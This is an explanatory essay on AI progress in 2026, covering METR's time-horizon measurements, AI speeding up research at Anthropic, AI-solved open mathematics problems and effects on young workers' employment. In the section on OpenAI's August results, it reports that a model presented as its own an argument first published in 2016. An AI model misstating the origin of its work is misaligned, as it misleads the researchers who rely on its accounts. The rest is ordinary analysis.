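*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. Identifying which of four files is a certain type of program takes a person about three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. METR hired professionals to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded.

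Each model then tried every task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR could fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and METR chooses *h* and *β* to match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, a model with an *h* of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times.

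A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about an hour, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a one-hour horizon can also be reliable on some one-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

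### From one hour to 27

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 after adding more long tasks. The first four rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
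| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The ranges widened because the best models had begun to solve even the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where they would fail. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result for Opus 4.6 to eight or 20 hours. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because paying one programmer to spend 160 hours on a task costs at least $8,000. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

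METR has since added harder tasks. With these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the small difference between the two doubling times means little.

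The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR overestimated how long every task takes by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for several kinds of error in the human times. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

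The choice of period makes a bigger difference. METR's January revision gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

### When would AI reach a month?

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times METR's figure of 27 hours. Reaching it would take 2.6 more doublings, or about 9.5 months at the recent rate and 18 months if the doubling time went back to seven months.

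| Projection from 27 hours in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2027 | About 270 hours | About 90 hours |
| Horizon reaches a working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

If the true horizon today is 13.5 hours rather than 27, each date comes one doubling time later. The date for a one-year horizon therefore depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point.

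The slower rate may return. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it was a small expense, but once it is a large one, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The post predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027, and METR's latest figures don't yet show it.

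Forecasts over a single year can be fairly accurate whichever rate they assume. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, made when Opus 4.5 was the best model. The older trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. After Opus 4.6, the forecaster decided that 24 hours was too low, but it turned out to be close.

### Shorter horizons on real work

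Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that horizons on real work are far shorter and are growing more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

His evidence comes from inside two AI companies. OpenAI published monthly success rates for its agents on research tasks in September and updated them in November, and Google released similar data with one of its Gemini models. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already adjusts for unclear or impossible tasks and broken tools. He compares these horizons with those that a model's score on a combined ability scale would predict for METR's tasks. The predictions, between six and nine hours, are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times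 too long for OpenAI. He calculates that AI 2027, a well-known 2025 forecast, was more than 100 times too high.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two groups of longer tasks. If METR's formula also holds for this work, and the tasks in each group are near the middle of its range, these rates imply the following horizons:

| OpenAI's agents on internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
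|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. The evidence is rough, though, because only two points determine each curve. One of the method's main creators also warns that with this kind of curve, better results on very long tasks can make the 80% horizon look shorter (METR, 2026).

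Part of Naam's gap comes from measuring different people's time. METR times professionals who are new to the project. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, 2.2 hours for them could be 11 to 40 hours for a contractor, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. At 80%, the same adjustment explains much of the 33-fold gap but leaves a factor of about 2 to 7. Naam knew about this difference and estimated it at up to tenfold.

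The rest probably reflects how untidy real work is. METR had already found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, where feedback is unclear or the model has to search for information it needs. It had also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Success varies widely even within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

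Models seem to be particularly weak at judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

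So Naam is right that nobody should read 27 hours as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. METR agrees, and adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. But the critic Nathan Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph* when he argues that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on real work tasks of two to four hours. There is strong evidence that what AI can sometimes do is growing rapidly, but much less evidence that AI is becoming dependable at the same pace.

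A fixed gap would also only cause a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the recent rate and three years at the older one. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay will be longer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it is reliable, because researchers can discard its failed attempts. METR tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR also conducted about 15 interviews and saw internal surveys and figures on how much code people produced. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

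METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the combined ability scale, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, they make almost two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. This is a jump of only about a year by the AI Impacts formula, but the change of pace matters more than the size of the jump, as it did with the jet cars.

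METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If the effects of the different causes simply add together, Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that these removals make METR's work harder to verify, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. METR acknowledges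 that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

The public evidence has other possible explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that it also fits a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR notes that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow and that the scale mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. It also says it might have underestimated the speed-up, among other reasons because there were signs that some growth rates had risen further. Some acceleration looks likely on the public evidence alone. The factor of two is less certain, and estimates of AI's share of it rely heavily on data that only METR and Anthropic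 have seen.

### Faster researchers and faster research

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model let them work far more than twice as fast, and up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's research wouldn't go 12 times as fast.

If half of a project is programming and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, AI that made the programming instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that if staff worked four times as fast, AI research as a whole would progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at other speeds, staff would have to work between five and six times as fast to double the rate of progress.

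METR has also tested how well models can do AI research on their own. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to beat a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so with $10,000 they would have made training about 4% faster. Newer models may do better, but these results fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI mostly assisted researchers and did little research by itself.

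### Whether earlier AI improved itself

In the earlier cycles, improvements in AI did little to make the next improvement easier. XCON could configure computers but couldn't help engineers write its next rule, and AlphaGo could play Go but couldn't help researchers design a better learning program.

The closest precedent is probably Eurisko, a program that the American researcher Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It could change its own rules of thumb, including those it used to find new rules. Lenat used it to win a national tournament in a space-battle game two years running. But the program depended on his guidance and didn't lead to a series of ever better programs.

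Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, so this kind of feedback is not new in technology. In AI, though, it would make forecasts based on the earlier booms less reliable. The pace of research in those booms depended on the number of researchers and their funding, so a loss of funding slowed research. If AI now does part of the research, progress could stay fast with fewer people, as long as companies can still pay for the computing power.

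### What would make the effect fade or grow

Better AI makes research faster, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation needs 30% more research than the one before. If each also makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next takes 6 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 5.2 months and the one after that 4.5. If each makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the intervals grow to 6.5 and then 7 months, so progress slows even though AI is still helping.

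A shortage of computing power for experiments would make the slower case more likely, as would continued weakness at tasks without checkable answers, such as choosing what to study next. AI's effect on the speed of research would grow if models began to do whole research projects without supervision. METR's staff heard of some signs that this would soon become more common at Anthropic. They saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and were not confident.

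Some observers expect the effect to grow very quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, less than a year away. METR's published findings don't establish that it will come so soon, and its test with the small language model suggests AI working alone was still far from this in mid-2026. But METR carried out the assessment because even partial feedback of this kind could be dangerous. If progress speeds up sharply, models could acquire extreme abilities before anyone has tested for them or prepared defences.

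## Open mathematical problems solved in 2026

AI's abilities are easier to test in mathematics than in office work, because a proof is either valid or invalid, while people disagree about whether AI's office work is any good. In 2026 AI solved hundreds of problems that had defeated mathematicians. These results make it possible to test the common claim that systems built by scaling can only recombine what was in their training data.

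The claim can mean that a model only repeats already published answers. One correct solution to an open problem refutes that. It can also mean that a model combines known techniques but never invents one. This is harder to test, because somebody has to read the proof and work out where its ideas came from.

### Old tools in an unexpected place

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that were already in print (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim that AI models only repeat existing work still looked plausible then.

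Seven months later an internal OpenAI model settled a problem that really was open. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found arrangements that gain roughly 1% more pairs with every doubling of the number of points. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, it used algebraic number theory, a decades-old field that the mathematicians involved considered far-fetched for a problem in plane geometry. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, thought a person would have needed to assume Erdős was wrong, spend serious time trying to prove it and know a rather specialised theory; the model met the last two requirements.

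An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) concluded that the model had applied existing ideas cleverly but introduced no new techniques. In August OpenAI published ten more results. One, on how tightly balls can be packed, depended on an argument that the model presented as its own. Scientific American reports that the argument first appeared in a 2016 paper. Until then, the evidence fitted the view that AI was combining known techniques very well.

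### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles made of many rules, each of which links two unknowns. For example, let *x*, *y* and *z* be whole numbers from 0 to 4, with arithmetic that wraps round after 4 like a clock with five hours, and take these rules:

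- *x* − *y* = 1
- *y* − *z* = 1
- *x* − *z* = 3

The first two rules imply that *x* − *z* = 2, so no choice of numbers satisfies all three.

Even a huge puzzle is easy when all the rules agree. You pick a value for one unknown, and the rules give the values of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. But if a random 1% of the rules are wrong, a chain of 100 rules has only a 37% chance of avoiding all the wrong ones (0.99^100 = 0.37), so mistakes soon spread through the puzzle.

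Khot conjectured that even if some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the rules, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a vast collection of problems that researchers believe have none. Each unknown must have many possible values, because with only five, random guessing already satisfies about a fifth of the rules.

The conjecture matters because it would make many problems hard to solve even approximately. Suppose you have to divide guests between two rooms so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. The best fast method known always separates at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more is NP-hard, and Aaronson mentions dozens of other problems with similar limits in *Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research*. Experts had no firm consensus that the conjecture was true. *New series of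 proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes four papers that got about halfway to a proof, after years in which some people had expected a refutation.

Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported in his October post *The Mathocalypse* that she thought the proof used a completely new construction. She then spent weeks studying it with Khot and other specialists. In a talk abstract posted on Planet Musings (2026), she identifies the innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test".

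A code here is a way of writing a message with enough redundancy that a checker can detect most cheating by reading a few symbols. The ordinary Hadamard code lists the sum of every possible selection of the message's digits, so a checker can pick two entries and see whether they add up to a third. Both that code and the practice of building hardness proofs around codes are decades old. The new construction therefore fits into an existing framework, but so do most new ideas that people have.

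### What a computer check settles

OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file matches the real problem. If someone defined "prime number" so badly that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that all primes are even. People also have to check that the proof assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms. These checks take much less work than reading the proof, but they don't show why the result is true. Moshkovitz had to work that out slowly, because OpenAI's written version was hard for people to read.

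### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the exact count of primes to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

If Riemann was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never far off. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis would guarantee an error below about 550 for a million, and below about 1.1 million for a trillion, which has 37.6 billion primes below it. It covers every number, whereas computers can only confirm such figures one at a time.

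On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says the proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines.

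Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what AI can do by itself than the October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

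The November proof may be stronger evidence of new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and that he had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. OpenAI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that researchers found many familiar ideas in that proof, which people "had toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, the November proof seemed to him to use completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew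 it was correct but didn't know what it was.

### A four-dimensional sphere that isn't smooth in the usual way

The surface of a ball is two-dimensional because two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, fix a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the same kind of object, but fixing a position on it takes four numbers. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if some one-to-one matching of their points is continuous in both directions. A stricter standard also requires the matching to be smooth in both directions.

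GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with *y* = *x*³. This formula pairs each number with exactly one other, and its curve is smooth. But its reverse, the cube root, has a vertical slope at zero, so the pairing fails the stricter test of being smooth in both directions. The two number lines still count as the same, because *y* = *x* passes. To show that two spaces differ, a mathematician has to prove that no pairing passes.

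The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) explains that methods for higher dimensions fail in four because they run into intersections they can't remove, and that the theory for three dimensions doesn't carry over.

In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The main paper uses an invariant from Khovanov homology, a theory about 25 years old. An invariant is something that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, so if it differs, no smooth matching exists. The Lean proof takes another route and covers only one exotic sphere, but one counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also construct infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean proof does not cover.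 Since both routes start from known theories, this result may resemble the Erdős one more than the Unique Games proof, though specialists only began to examine the papers on 5 December.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

A few famous cases could give a misleading picture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by LessWrong forum user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

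Those 32 are more than the total from 1992 to 2025. By the AI Impacts formula, half a year brought more than 34 years of progress at the earlier average rate. This is a jump of over 33 years, compared with three to six for AlexNet. Even at the previous record of four a year, solving 32 problems would have taken eight years. Mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which isn't quite the same as how hard or important it is, but the change is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

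Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (Tsai, 2026) records the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark in August that the most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples. One counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and a computer can try a great many candidates. But some counterexamples are as demanding as any proof, as the exotic sphere shows.

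Some results also contradicted what experts believed, and so presumably most of what the models had read. In late October an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most researchers had thought was true. The hypothesis is roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are in the group that will explain the proof.

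So these systems do more than repeat their training data. The claim that they only combine known techniques fits the Erdős result but not Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof. The claim could still hold if a new code counts as a combination of older ones, but by that standard human mathematicians only recombine things too. AI has not clearly built a new theory in the way that mathematicians once invented negative numbers, which made it possible to subtract three from two.

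### New results from a familiar design

Whether the results are new is a separate question from whether the system that produced them is new, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind its December papers, so outsiders can't inspect it, but the public evidence suggests steady improvement of a known kind of system. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its August results came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model.

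Older models could also produce some of these results when asked. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the Erdős result. Zvi gives a similar case from August, in which two other models proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. These tests somewhat overstate what the older models could do, because the people running them already knew that the problems had solutions. Still, they suggest that part of the sudden increase in solved problems came from trying more problems.

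Results can therefore improve even when the design stays the same. Someone who judged progress only by whether a new design had replaced the transformer would have missed the largest jump in the record.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, and Lean can check any proof written out in full. Failed attempts at a proof also do little harm. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems and contained 372 families of papers. If each family stands for one problem, the model failed on about nine in ten. A hospital could not try treatments on patients if it expected that many to fail.

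Some failures still got through. Peter Woit of Columbia University complained in *Slopocalypse* that some of the October proofs were wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean version. Woit also argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that solved problems are only a proxy for it. The models did worst at explaining their work clearly, which no program can check. The physicist Matt Strassler, also on Planet Musings, found most of the October papers extremely difficult to read and doubted that there were enough experts to digest them all. METR found much the same weakness on untidy real-world work, and here it appears in the field where AI is strongest.

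The need for experiments is another obstacle. Strassler writes that AI could propose seven theories of quantum gravity, but that only experiments can show which of them describes our universe. Experiments take time and equipment, and producing theories faster doesn't make the experiments run faster.

Plenty of work outside mathematics can be checked quickly. Programmers can run tests on software, and engineers can simulate many designs before building one. Understanding AI suggests that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still fail at planning a wedding, and a wedding plan can't be tested until the wedding day.

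## Entry-level jobs since 2022

AI can settle a famous conjecture without putting anyone out of work, so its effect on jobs has to be measured separately. The best-known measurement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which finds no general loss of jobs in American payroll records up to June 2026. But it also finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below what it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations.

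### Payroll records and exposure scores

The records come from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The economists use only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a new ADP client isn't mistaken for new hiring. That leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

They then score each occupation's exposure to AI, using ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 rated the individual tasks in each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half if the model would need extra software. For example, if an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a model could halve the time for four of them by itself and for two more with extra software, the occupation scores (4 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

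The economists rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups. The top two groups are the "exposed" occupations, such as software developer and customer service representative. The other three, which include nursing aides, are the comparison group. The score measures what a language model could speed up, which may differ a lot from what employers use it for.

### What the 19% measures

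Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. The paper derives its figure the same way.

That is not a 19% loss of jobs. About 57% of the young workers were in exposed occupations at the start, so for every 1,000 of them the numbers look like this:

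| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 570 | 507 | Down 11% |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 | Up 10% |
| All occupations | 1,000 | 980 | Down 2% |

With 10% growth, the exposed occupations would have had 627 young workers. They had 507, which is 120 (19%) fewer. But the number actually fell by only 63, and growth in the other occupations offset most of that fall in the total.

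Such a gap can appear even when no jobs disappear. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 young people work as nursing aides instead of in customer service, and nothing else changes. Exposed employment drops from 570 to 520 and other employment rises from 430 to 480. The gap is 18%, although all 1,000 still have jobs. The economists checked whether more workers were switching between the groups and found little change, but that check can't detect people who would have become programmers but took a different first job.

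Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

### Why earlier versions gave 13% and 16%

The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a decline of 13%, and the November version reported 16% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Both figures came from comparing exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm in the same month, which is a different calculation from the one behind the new number. Newspapers have still put the earlier figures next to the new one, and The Indian Express wrote that the gap "was measured at 13 per cent last year".

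The choice of comparison matters if, for example, a software company employs mostly young programmers and shrinks because interest rates have risen. The simple comparison counts every lost job as part of the AI gap, while the within-firm comparison removes whatever affects the whole company equally. By the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so it grew by four percentage points, not six, in 11 months.

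The within-firm result has also become weaker. In August 2025 the estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations was a decline of 11.7 log points (for small changes, a log point is roughly 1%). Since then the economists have improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. With the original rules for selecting firms, the new data give a decline of 5.3 log points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8. The economists now lead with the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. That is reasonable, but the simple comparison rules out fewer other explanations.

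### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations comes from hiring, not from those in exposed jobs leaving more often. Hiring and departures have both slowed across the sample since 2022, and departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Slower hiring is enough to shrink this age group quickly, because people leave it by getting older. If a firm has 100 workers spread evenly from 22 to 25, about 25 of them turn 26 each year, and the firm has to hire 25 new ones to keep the group the same size. If it hires 20, the group shrinks by 5% in a year without any dismissals. Groups of older workers refill as younger colleagues age into them, so they depend much less on hiring.

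This also means that any general slowdown in hiring hurts the young most. ECB economists say young workers in the euro area also suffer disproportionately whenever the economy weakens. The effect could be strongest in occupations exposed to AI, since many require a degree and people enter them only at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so late entry can't be the whole explanation.

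How people use AI seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over completely to its model Claude or work through them with it. Employment among young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but didn't fall in the same way where they mostly work with the model.

One possible reason is that new graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and language models also learn from text. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. The economists had another language model score 7,514 job titles for both kinds of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. This evidence is only suggestive, because the first result is no longer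 statistically significant once the economists account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

### Education, the pandemic and national surveys

Education is also the biggest difficulty for the main result. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference shrinks to 9 points, which is only just distinguishable from chance. In the larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, the difference shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer distinguishable from chance.

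Something other than AI may have hurt educated young workers, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. Or education itself may expose them to AI, because AI is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth.

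The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when much office work could continue from home, and then lost ground. *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study that found the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rising from early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the relative position of exposed young workers had only returned to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022. If the decline were just a return to normal, it should have stopped there, but it went on for more than three years.

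The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many jobs exposed to AI to represent the whole country.

The economists compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth among young workers differed between the most and least exposed fifths by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, a difference that could be due to chance. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the discrepancy. Without the weights, the difference in the survey is 4.7 points.

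The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the difference is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Those sectors employ 24% of young workers nationally but only 16% of those in the ADP sample. The decline therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but 19% is probably too high nationally.

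Remote work is the main rival explanation. Beginners may be harder to train and supervise from a distance, and jobs that people can do from home are often also exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in online career profiles that the link with AI mostly disappears once they account for remote work. When the Stanford economists repeated the test on ADP data, the link with AI survived and the one with remote work shrank. They also found the gap in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two groups used different data, so neither result settles the matter.

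Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet determine how much of the gap AI caused.

### Graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026

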